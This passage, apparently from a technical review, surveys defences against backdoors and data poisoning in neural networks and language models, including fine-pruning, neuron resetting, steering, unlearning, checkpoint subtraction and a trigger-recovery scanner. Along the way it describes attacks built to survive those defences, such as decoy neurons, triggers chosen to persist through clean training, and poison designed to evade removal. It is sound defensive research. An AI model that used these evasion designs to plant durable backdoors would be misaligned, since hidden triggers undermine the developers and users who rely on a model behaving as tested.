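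Other experiments show no consistent effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect only for the attack that leaks private instructions. When Cui and colleagues tested the trigger chosen for easy learning, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time after training on clean reviews in a model with half a billion weights, but only 4% of the time in one with 1.5 billion. Llama 70B lost some backdoors that Llama 8B kept. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested, but frontier models are so much bigger that this is a long extrapolation.

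A backdoor may be easier to remove if the poison changed fewer weights. Souly and colleagues suggest this to explain why a model as large as GPT-3.5-turbo lost most of its backdoor so easily. They assume that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only an adapter, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights. Their own results with Pythia don't fit this explanation, because the poison could alter all of that model's weights and the backdoor still fell even closer to zero. Sanderson and colleagues also changed all the weights when they planted their backdoor, and clean DPO still suppressed it. Cui and colleagues planted backdoors by editing only selected weights, and these hardly faded, although they had worked only about half the time to begin with. None of these teams varied the number of weights changed while keeping the trigger, the behaviour and the later training the same.

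## Pruning and editing the parts of the network that carry a backdoor

Clean training can leave a backdoor intact because ordinary text hardly changes the weights behind it. But a defender might find the backdoor by looking for neurons that never respond to ordinary inputs. Deleting those neurons does little harm to normal performance and may remove the backdoor. Engineers were already pruning networks this way to make them run faster.

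Pruning works perfectly in the two-weight model because a defender can see that w₂ contributes nothing on ordinary documents, even without knowing anything about the trigger.

### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tested the idea on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. They planted a backdoor in each one. A particular pair of sunglasses, for example, made the face network identify anyone as the same chosen person. Their defence has four steps:

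1. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in one late layer.
2. They delete the least active neuron, check the network's accuracy on clean inputs, and repeat.
3. They stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, which was 4% in these tests.
4. They fine-tune what is left on clean data, which took a few minutes.

The early deletions have no effect because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate those neurons. Further deletions disable the backdoor while accuracy stays high, and after that accuracy falls too. In the three networks, the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A defender without the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has failed, so they have to delete neurons until accuracy suffers and hope that they have deleted enough.

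Pruning without the final fine-tuning cut attack success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues then tried to beat their own defence by building networks in which the normal task and the backdoor used the same small group of neurons. The other neurons were inactive decoys, which pruning removed first. In the face network, attack success didn't drop until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%. In the speech network, bringing attack success down to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55%.

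Average activity on clean inputs can't reveal that a neuron is shared with a backdoor, because a trigger can push the neuron's output higher than clean inputs do. But clean inputs also activate shared neurons, so fine-tuning on clean data changes their weights. The table gives attack success rates for both kinds of backdoor.

| Network | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
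|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | Built to evade pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Built to evade pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Built to evade pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Combining pruning with fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign figures look worse partly because any misreading of a triggered sign counted as a success for the attacker. Fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor from the face network, which doesn't fit the theory that idle neurons protect a backdoor from fine-tuning.

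Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might find weights that clean fine-tuning would change only slightly, leaving the backdoor intact. Cui and colleagues later came close to this in language models with a trigger chosen to last. As a defense, Liu and colleagues had suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, because fine-tuning would then amount to training from scratch.

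### Pruning in language models

Pruning relies on the backdoor being in dormant neurons, and some backdoors in language models are. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes one that an attacker creates by reprogramming such neurons. But an attacker who only poisons the training data can't choose where the backdoor ends up.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested pruning against five data-poisoning attacks on Llama 2 7B. The table gives averages over the five attacks. A rise in perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens instead of 8.

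| Planted behaviour | Attack success before | After pruning | Perplexity before | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary requests | 84.1% | 27.2% | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Complies with harmful requests | 84.2% | 85.7% | 7.4 | 11.3 |

The 84.2% starting rate comes from the benchmark's main results. Its defence results list 96.1% instead, but those figures match the ones it reports for a different task and seem to be a copying error. Measured against 84.2%, pruning did nothing to the second backdoor. It may even have damaged the model's safety training, in which case the model would comply whether or not the trigger was present.

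Fine-tuning alone reduced the refusal backdoor to 38.0% without raising perplexity. Pruning brought it about 11 percentage points lower still, but made the model much worse.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, offer a reason why backdoors are hard to prune. They planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B themselves, so they could undo the poisoned changes in selected parts of the model. The backdoor stopped working when they undid every change to the MLPs, but not when they undid every change to the attention heads. Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers of the model's 32 did not remove it. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the changes between layers.

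Undoing the changes to 12 layers stopped the backdoor even though about 20 altered layers remained, so Li and Kim go too far in concluding that any one layer can activate it. Still, a defender who prunes a single layer, as Liu and colleagues did, is unlikely to remove a backdoor with this much redundancy.

Yu and colleagues had weakened some backdoors in the same model by switching off attention heads. The two findings are compatible because a head can pass on the trigger's signal using weights that the poisoning never changed.

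### Planting new backdoors to locate an old one

Li and Kim then developed a repair for a defender who has no trigger, no knowledge of the planted behaviour and no clean version of the model. They make several pairs of copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean data, and the other on the same data plus a new backdoor of their own, with a different trigger and behaviour each time. For every neuron, they subtract the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's:

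Δ = weights after clean data and new backdoor − weights after clean data

score of neuron = average size of Δ + 0.01 × average agreement between the Δs

Agreement is the cosine similarity between two pairs' Δs, with negative values counted as zero. A high score means planting a backdoor changes the neuron a lot, and in a similar direction whatever the backdoor is. Li and Kim reset the highest-scoring MLP neurons to random values, 3% of them in Llama 2 7B and 8% in the 13B version. They then fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples.

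The subtraction cancels any backdoor already in the model, because both copies have it. The scores therefore show where a new backdoor would form, and the repair works only if the old one uses the same neurons, which it mostly did in these tests. The table gives the average attack success rate over five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the printed averages are slightly off.

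| Model | Planted behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Fine-pruning | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Negative or insulting answers | 28.2% | 29.2% | 13.4% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 13B | Negative or insulting answers | 52.4% | 52.2% | 44.1% | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| 7B | Refusal | 82.0% | 82.7% | 65.8% | 45.6% | 6.7% |
| 13B | Refusal | 87.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 26.5% |

This is a strong result for a defender who knows so little, but the backdoor still works on a quarter of triggered prompts. The comparison with pruning also favours the new method, because Li and Kim made the pruning baseline delete the same share of neurons as their own repair, 3% or 8%, and chose them by the size of their weights rather than by inactivity. Liu and colleagues kept deleting neurons until accuracy fell, which took most of a layer. *BackdoorLLM* found that pruning had a larger effect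 on the 7B model's refusals, but also caused a larger loss of ability.

A test of the scoring formula suggests that agreement contributes little to the method's success in finding the backdoor. On one refusal backdoor that always worked before repair, ranking neurons only by the size of the change reduced attack success to 10.3%. Ranking them only by agreement reduced it to 77.0%, and the full formula reduced it to 10.7%. Agreement did help preserve a little ordinary ability. The number of pairs mattered much more, with attack success falling from 40.9% with one pair to 10.7% with six.

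Li and Kim measured ordinary ability after repairing one of the insult backdoors. For the 7B model, the results were:

| Test | Never poisoned | Poisoned | Pruned | Fine-pruned | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with fixed options, eight tests | 66.3% | 62.8% | 61.6% | 66.3% | 64.6% |
| School mathematics | 23.0% | 13.6% | 7.5% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| Open conversation, out of 10 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

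The repaired model performed better than the attacker's version but worse than the original. Some of the improvement came from the final fine-tuning, which on its own raised the conversation score to 5.8. Pruning without fine-tuning made every score worse. It lowered the score on the fixed-option questions by about one point but removed nearly half of the remaining score in mathematics, so someone who ran only the fixed-option tests would have thought the pruning harmless.

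A real defender would also struggle to choose the repair's settings. The share of neurons to reset differs between models, and for a Mistral model Li and Kim also let the repair suppress attention heads. Without a working trigger, a defender can measure how much of the model's ability each setting destroys but not how much of the backdoor it removes. Liu and colleagues' defender had the same problem deciding when to stop pruning.

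For backdoors confined to an adapter, Li and Kim set 35% or 40% of the adapter's MLP changes to zero, and attack success fell to between 0.9% and 12.9%. This is useful mainly to someone who wants to keep the rest of what the adapter learned, since otherwise they could discard the adapter.

*Plato's Form* (2026) uses a related method, designed as a service that could check many customers' models. It compares a suspect model with a pattern drawn from a collection of paired clean and backdoored models, finds the layers that match the pattern, and suppresses only the matching components. In tests on two models, it balanced removing the backdoor and preserving ability better than six other defences. A model with no backdoor matches the pattern only weakly, so the repair does it little harm, which is useful when most submitted models are probably clean. But the service needs a collection that resembles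 the attacks its customers face.

### Steering the model away from a backdoor

A defender can also leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activity of a layer:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Steering, which adds a direction to the model's residual stream, resembles pruning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that each MLP neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Pruning a neuron removes a contribution that was present only in some contexts, while steering usually adds the same one in every context. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can only suppress a backdoor, which returns when someone runs the model without the added direction.

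*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights each. The work was intended for people who download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to no longer refuse requests. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 of these, mostly from individual uploaders. An abliterated model's weights already differ from the original's, so a difference alone is not a sign of a backdoor.

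The first steering direction tested was a general one that a user could build without knowing the trigger. It came from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models from their internal activity. It worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

The random directions are an important control because a large enough push in any direction disrupts whatever the model is doing, including a backdoor. Without them, a fall in attack success might have looked like evidence that the general direction worked. The failure doesn't contradict the earlier detection work, because a signal may reliably indicate a backdoor without helping to cause it, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

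A direction built from the trigger itself worked better. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues had similar success steering against known backdoors, making about 80% of backdoored responses safe. They could also convert a direction found in one model for use in another, but they had fine-tuned both models on the same backdoor data. A user who knows the trigger could simply block prompts that contain it, at least if it is a fixed string. Steering would be more useful against a trigger with many wordings, if a direction built from some of them also worked on the rest.

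Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Li and Kim's pruned model showed a similar pattern. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few options correctly once, while a written answer requires hundreds of choices, each building on the last, so a small disturbance has many more chances to cause an error.

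### What a precise repair would need

Removing a backdoor directly would require knowing which parts of the model it depends on, what else those parts do, and whether other parts would take over without them. The best results so far each provide only part of this knowledge. Antoun and colleagues nearly eliminated Gaperon's French backdoor by switching off certain features, but they knew the trigger. Li and Kim did not need to know the trigger, but they reset thousands of neurons without establishing what any of them did.

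Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, is still far from providing such an account. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the planted behaviour and used a model's internal activity to look for the trigger, the situation that sets off the backdoor. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Even if they had succeeded, they would have identified only the trigger, which is far from knowing which weights to change.

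Comparing a model with its earlier version is more promising for backdoors planted in fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An auditor who has a trusted original can also go back to it, so the comparison is most useful when the fine-tuning taught the model something worth keeping. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A neuron that serves the backdoor may therefore still perform its original function, which makes it harder to remove the backdoor without damaging other abilities.

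## Unlearning when the poisoned examples are known

Machine unlearning starts from the training examples, whereas pruning and steering look for the parts of the network that carry a backdoor. It aims to make a trained model behave as if chosen examples had never been in its data, using far less computation than retraining. The best case for a defender is to have a complete list of the poisoned examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods with such a list in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, and none matched retraining against every kind of poison.

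### What the methods do to the weights

The simplest method is to continue training on everything except the poison:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error on the rest

One method is to keep training the model on clean data only and rely on it forgetting the poisoned examples it no longer sees. In the two-weight example, this training never changes the trigger's weight. A variant adds random noise to every training step, which also changes weights that the clean gradients don't affect.

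Training in reverse, or gradient ascent, uses only the poison and flips the sign:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the error on the poison

Each step makes the poisoned answers less likely. The error can't fall below zero but it can rise without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point, and it also changes weights that the model needs for other tasks. To limit the damage, a developer can train forwards on the rest at the same time. Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the two parts very unequal shares, minimising

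0.999 × error on the rest − 0.001 × error on the poison

Another approach freezes most of the network and changes only the last few layers, in this case three. The developer either resets those layers to random values and retrains them on the data without the poisoned examples, or continues training them on that data without a reset. Anything the earlier layers learned from the poison stays.

In a teacher-student scheme called SCRUB, the poisoned model is the teacher and its weights stay fixed. The student starts as a copy and learns to agree with the teacher on clean examples but disagree on poisoned ones:

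student's loss = disagreement on the rest + error on the rest − disagreement on the poison

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) involves no further training. A program estimates how important each weight is for the poison and for the training set as a whole, from the size of the gradients. If a weight is disproportionately important for the poison, the program shrinks it:

new weight = old weight × min(1, λ × importance for all data / importance for the poison)

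The developer sets λ and the threshold. SSD resembles pruning, except that the poisoned examples show which weights to shrink.

### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed each method up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. This is generous, since 10% of the middle estimate for retraining a model the size of Grok 4 would be about $130 million.

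They used two models. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The other was a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether 25,000 film reviews were positive or negative. In most tests, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data was poison, of four kinds:

- A general attack on the image classifier lowered its accuracy on all pictures.
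- A targeted attack made it misread one chosen picture.
- A backdoor made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer for any review that contained a trigger word.
- Random noise, added to pictures or to the numbers that represent words, did no harm but left a trace that the researchers could measure.

The table shows results for the image classifier with 1.5% poison. The last column gives the share of noise-poisoned pictures that a test could still identify while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, so guessing would identify 1%. Dashes mark figures the paper does not give clearly.

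| Method | Accuracy after general attack | Accuracy after noise poison | Noise still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | – | 2.8% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| Continued training | 87.7% | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Continued training with added noise | – | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 71.2% | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| Last layers reset and retrained | 49.9% | 88.8% | 2.6% |
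| Training in reverse | 10.0% | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Training in reverse and forwards | 10.0% | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Teacher-student | 85.5% | – | – |

Plain continued training raised accuracy from 81.67% to 87.71%, about four-fifths of the way to the 89.24% that retraining achieved. It did better with 2.5% poison, raising accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%. But it left the noise trace unchanged. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe the teacher-student scheme as failing completely on the general attack, though by their figures it recovered half of the lost accuracy.

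Changing only the last layers left the classifier worse than the poisoned original, which suggests that much of the damage was in the frozen layers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models. Retraining every weight of a poisoned 3-billion-weight Qwen model cut attack success from 90.3% to 20.6%. Retraining only the MLPs in the first 23 of its 36 layers cut it to 31.9%, compared with 56.4% for those in the last 23.

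No method removed the backdoor from GPT-2. Resetting its last layers reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews to zero, probably because the model could no longer produce the words it needed. The noise trace in GPT-2 was easier to reduce. With 2.5% poison, a test that wrongly flagged 10% of clean reviews identified 14.3% of the poisoned ones. Continued training with added noise lowered this to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but accuracy ended at 81.4%, compared with 88.5% after retraining.

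Some of these attacks are unrealistic. The general attack could change the poisoned pictures without limit, so a person might have noticed the changes. The targeted attack worked on only about 30% of the pictures tried. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much a method's measured success depends on the choice of poison. *MUBox* (2025) found a similar split in image classifiers. Several methods that undid the effect of wrong labels left a backdoor's success rate high, even though the defender had identified all the poison.

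### Why a membership test passed methods that had failed

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership inference test, which predicts whether an example was in the training data. The standard version predicts that it was if the model's error on the example is below a threshold. If the unlearning worked, the test should flag the removed examples no more often than examples the model was never trained on.

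Most of the eight methods looked successful by this standard. But the test had detected almost none of the poisoned examples even before unlearning, at least when false alarms were limited to 1%, so its failure to detect them afterward doesn't show that they were removed. Low error on a picture is weak evidence that a classifier was trained on it, because a good classifier also has low error on many pictures it has never seen.

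The error a model should have on the removed examples after unlearning depends on what the developer removed. A model retrained without some ordinary pictures should still classify most of them correctly, while a model retrained without an entire class should get that class wrong. A high error on the removed examples therefore doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded.

The noise-based test avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly what they added to each picture. They compute the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels of the original, clean picture, and compare its direction with that of the noise:

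score = (gradient · noise) / (size of the noise per pixel × length of the gradient)

If the model has no trace of the noise, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one experiment, the poisoned model's mean was 0.35 away from zero, and continued training with added noise reduced this only to 0.23. With a shift that small, any single picture is nearly impossible to identify. But chance would rarely move the average over 750 pictures by more than about 0.07, so a shift of 0.23 is clear evidence that a trace remains.

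The test is good for judging an unlearning method, but a developer can't use it to check whether an attacker's poison is gone, because someone has to plant the noise before training and keep a record of it. A remaining trace of the noise also isn't necessarily dangerous, since the noise itself was harmless.

### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, trained on features from an image network. Retraining without the poisoned examples shifted the weights much further than retraining without random clean ones.

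Their other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data does not reach. They tested this with linear regression on 10,000 synthetic data points. Each step of clean training was nearly at a right angle to the direction back to the unpoisoned model, so it made almost no progress towards undoing the poison. The experiment also supports the first explanation, since it took 3,200 ordinary points to move the weights as far as 1,000 poisoned ones.

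These tests are possible in simple models because each dataset has one best setting of the weights, so the direction from the poisoned weights back to the clean ones is well defined. Deep networks have no single best setting, and there is no direct evidence for either explanation in these networks. Continued training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the general attack, so gradients from clean data must have corrected much of that damage. The second explanation seems more plausible for backdoors, because clean text rarely contains the trigger.

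If training on clean data can't undo the poison's effect, a method has to train on the poison itself. Training in reverse on the poisoned examples pushes the model away from the poisoned answer but doesn't show it the right one. A complete list of those examples can also reveal the trigger, which a developer can then pair with normal responses and train the model on in the usual way, as Bouger and colleagues did. This can also weaken some backdoors whose triggers are unknown. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reports that accurate knowledge of the trigger greatly reduced attack success in five backdoored language models with little loss of ability. With poor guesses at the trigger, attack success stayed between 39% and 100%.

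### When some of the poison is missing from the list

In practice, defenders rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of an image classifier's training data, or 500 pictures, by adding a small patch of white pixels and a wrong label to each. They then gave the defender a random 10% to 100% of the poisoned pictures.

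Retraining without the known poisoned pictures had no effect on the backdoor when the defender knew fewer than 80% of them. Even 80% was not enough to remove it, because 100 poisoned pictures were still in the data. Methods that continue training on the remaining data failed for the same reason.

SSD removed this backdoor when the defender knew only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures, or 10%. It uses the known poison to find which weights to shrink and does no further training, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from the other 450. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points on a dataset with ten classes and by 3.3 points on one with a hundred.

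SSD failed completely when the attacker had instead swapped the labels of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues compared how important each weight was for the manipulated pictures and for the rest. With the patch, a few weights were about 800 times as important for the manipulated pictures, but with swapped labels no weight reached 200 times. Shrinking a few weights can therefore remove a simple trigger but not a confusion that involves many weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD also failed against their noise poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned examples. They think their attacks were more carefully designed than the ones SSD had defeated.

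Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain why backdoors are especially hard to remove when only some of the poisoned examples are known. If an attacker gives random wrong labels to random pictures, any that are missed have little effect on how the model labels other pictures. But pictures that share a trigger all teach the model the same rule, so a few missed ones are enough to make it apply that rule to every other picture with the trigger.

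Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method on the assumption that training on the remaining data will reintroduce the poison, so they try to control where the network stores it. They add new neurons and weaken the old backdoor using only the known poison. They then train on the remaining data in a way that directs the undiscovered poison into the new neurons, and finally remove those neurons. The method worked for random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger, with as little as 10% of the poison known, but they tested it only on image classifiers.

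In these experiments, the known poison was a random sample of all the poison. In practice, a defender is more likely to find the most obvious examples, and could learn little from them about the ones still hidden.

### Results on larger language models

The models in these comparisons are small and old. Tests on language models with up to 13 billion weights have had better results against some kinds of poison, but nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on models of that size.

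Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*, trained Llama 3 8B on 3,000 passages with false facts about 50 famous people. They then gave each method the complete set of passages and checked whether the model returned to the correct facts. One of the methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is training in reverse with a brake:

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (probability now / probability before unlearning)^β)

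Here the probability is that of the unwanted text. As the text becomes less likely, the loss approaches zero and the updates shrink, and β controls how gradually this happens. Plain training in reverse keeps pushing the probability down without this slowdown. Another test used Wikipedia passages in which common names had been replaced with those of five famous people. The table gives accuracy on questions about the people affected.

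| Model | False facts | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| After the poison | 45.7% | 30.9% |
| Training in reverse | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 31.2% |

NPO nearly restored the model in the first test without seeing any correct facts, so the poison must have covered up much of the original knowledge without destroying it. Of the facts the poisoned model got wrong, training in reverse recovered 21% and replaced the false answer with a different wrong one for 66%. Goel and colleagues had seen the opposite on medical scans with only two labels, where moving away from the wrong answer leads to the right one.

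Every method failed on the swapped names, even though the defender still had all the poisoned examples. The first test was also easier than a real repair in one respect, because the poison had changed only an adapter, and deleting the adapter would have restored the original model exactly.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) also suggests that trigger-free poison is easier to remove. Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned nine models that summarise documents, the largest with 13 billion weights, so that the summaries became hostile, toxic, biased or false. They found suspect examples with influence functions and then trained in reverse on them. This restored an average of 85.3% of the original behaviour with between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for retraining, and almost no loss on the usual measure of summary quality. When the poison was designed to evade the defence,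 the method restored 78% to 82%. A developer can monitor a change that appears in every summary while training in reverse, which may help them stop at the right point, but they can't monitor a backdoor this way without knowing its trigger.

*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) tested a method for removing backdoors from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. About a tenth of the fine-tuning examples contained a trigger followed by irrelevant science fiction. The defender had only a small sample of the poisoned examples and about three times as many clean ones. The method trains in reverse on the poisoned examples and normally on the clean ones, weighting each example by its estimated influence on the others. The attack success rate was lower than with training in reverse alone or two other methods, including on related triggers that were not in the training data. On one dataset, the method was 77 times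 faster than retraining an adapter on clean data. However, retraining an adapter already takes little compute, and beating other unlearning methods is a lower standard than matching retraining.

### Subtracting what an earlier checkpoint learns

NPO's success with false facts did not carry over to a later test on the same benchmark. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, used versions of Llama and OLMo with 7 or 8 billion weights and compared the usual methods with a new one that needs a checkpoint from before the poison. The developer trains the old checkpoint on the poison alone, measures how its weights change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the current model:

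repaired weights = current weights − α × (checkpoint after poison − checkpoint before poison)

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the false facts | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| Trained on them, no repair | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Training in reverse and forwards | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| NPO | 48.5% | 34.7% |
| Subtraction, checkpoint from just before the poison | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Subtraction, much older checkpoint | 59.4% | 45.7% |

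The subtraction came within two percentage points of the never-poisoned models. It is only approximate, as is subtracting the poison's logged updates, which failed in the two-weight model, but here the developer can adjust α to compensate. For OLMo, even the oldest checkpoint gave a useful repair, though it had been trained on only 500 billion of the roughly 4 trillion pretraining tokens.

The false facts came last in these training runs, so a developer could have gotten a clean model by going back to the checkpoint. The method is more useful when there is later training worth keeping. To test that case, the researchers taught a 1-billion-weight model about invented authors and then trained it on 20 million tokens of web text. After the subtraction, the model had forgotten the unwanted facts on 83% of questions, the same rate as a model that had never learned them. But it was less successful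 at reproducing that model's behavior, since its answer was the closest match to that model's answer on only 45% of questions.

### Why the order of training matters

The effect of unlearning poisoned examples depends on when the model learned from them, which a list of the examples doesn't include. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders. They then applied identical unlearning to one dataset, which had taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the results differed widely. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, training in reverse reduced the log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

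They also prove a result for linear models. Suppose two models have trained on the same data in different orders, and a developer trains both in reverse on the same examples. In any direction that those examples affect, the gap between the models' weights grows as

gap after *t* steps = (1 + ρ)ᵗ × gap at the start

where ρ depends on the step size and the examples. With ρ = 0.05, the gap is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. At least one of the models must then move away from any fixed target, including the model that retraining would produce. The proof does not cover methods that also use clean data or earlier checkpoints, and the experiments did not involve poison.

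Refusals were usually slowest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. If poison behaves the same way, unlearning would work worst on poison learned late in training, which a developer can remove by returning to an earlier checkpoint and repeating a little training. Unlearning would be most useful for poison learned early, because returning to a checkpoint from before the poison would mean repeating most of the training.

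### Passing one test and failing another

Poison is a demanding test of unlearning because the unwanted behaviour doesn't have to repeat any of the training text. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", argues that a model can avoid reciting a passage but still show its influence, and that a test with poison checks for that influence.

In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on 29 books and then tried to remove four. After NPO, the model was no more likely to recite the four books than a model that had never been trained on them. But a membership test based on the least likely words in each passage still identified them with a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.45 for the model never trained on them. Subtraction from the latest checkpoint lowered the score to 0.37. If a membership test still detects removed text, that is therefore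 good evidence that something remains, though a failure to detect it may mean little.

Knowledge that survives unlearning can also resurface. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that methods based on training in reverse often suppress knowledge without erasing it. Some models recovered supposedly forgotten information after fine-tuning on related but harmless text. Fu and Gao saw a similar weakness in their repaired adapter, but they had to use poisoned examples to revive the backdoor. If harmless text could also revive an unlearned backdoor, a customer's ordinary fine-tuning might undo the repair in a model that had passed every test before release.

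## Removing an unknown backdoor and checking that it is gone

A defender usually doesn't know what triggers the backdoor or what it would make the model do, because they downloaded the model or trained it on text they can't search thoroughly. They can try to recover the trigger from the model and then train the model to ignore it, or they can use a repair that doesn't need the trigger. Repairs of the second kind have now stopped most of the backdoors researchers tried them on, which is the best evidence that poison can be removed from weights.

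### Getting a model to recite its poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for triggers using only the model's own files. It relies on memorisation. Language models can recite pieces of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study recited poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

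1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It does this 510 times, varying how the model picks each word.
2. It searches the outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into short candidates, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction.
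4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions, and a low score is suspicious:

score = *a* × attention from question to candidate + *b* × uncertainty about the next word + *c* × log probability of the usual answer

All three terms tend to fall when the candidate is the real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely.

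The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produces insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. On the Llama 3.1 8B models with the fixed sentence, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

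The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it will often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The detection rates are better evidence of how the method performs across different models than across different backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 39 of the 41 fixed-sentence models themselves, all with the same trigger and the same sentence. They also assume that the model learned the backdoor in fine-tuning. A model might reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from pretraining much less readily, which they did not test. The method can only reconstruct a trigger that is a string, not one that is a situation, like the Linux kernel code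 in AISLE's example.

The scanner's first three steps need no knowledge of the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but the last step used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would need a measure for every kind of misbehaviour they could think of.

### What a defender can do with a recovered trigger

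The scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) covers removal. Its defender has the weights and the trigger, but no clean copy of the model and none of its training data. They can add the trigger to any prompt, see how the model responds, and edit the weights until it answers as if the trigger were absent. However, *From Poisoned to Aware* found that a rough guess at the trigger may not be good enough for a repair.

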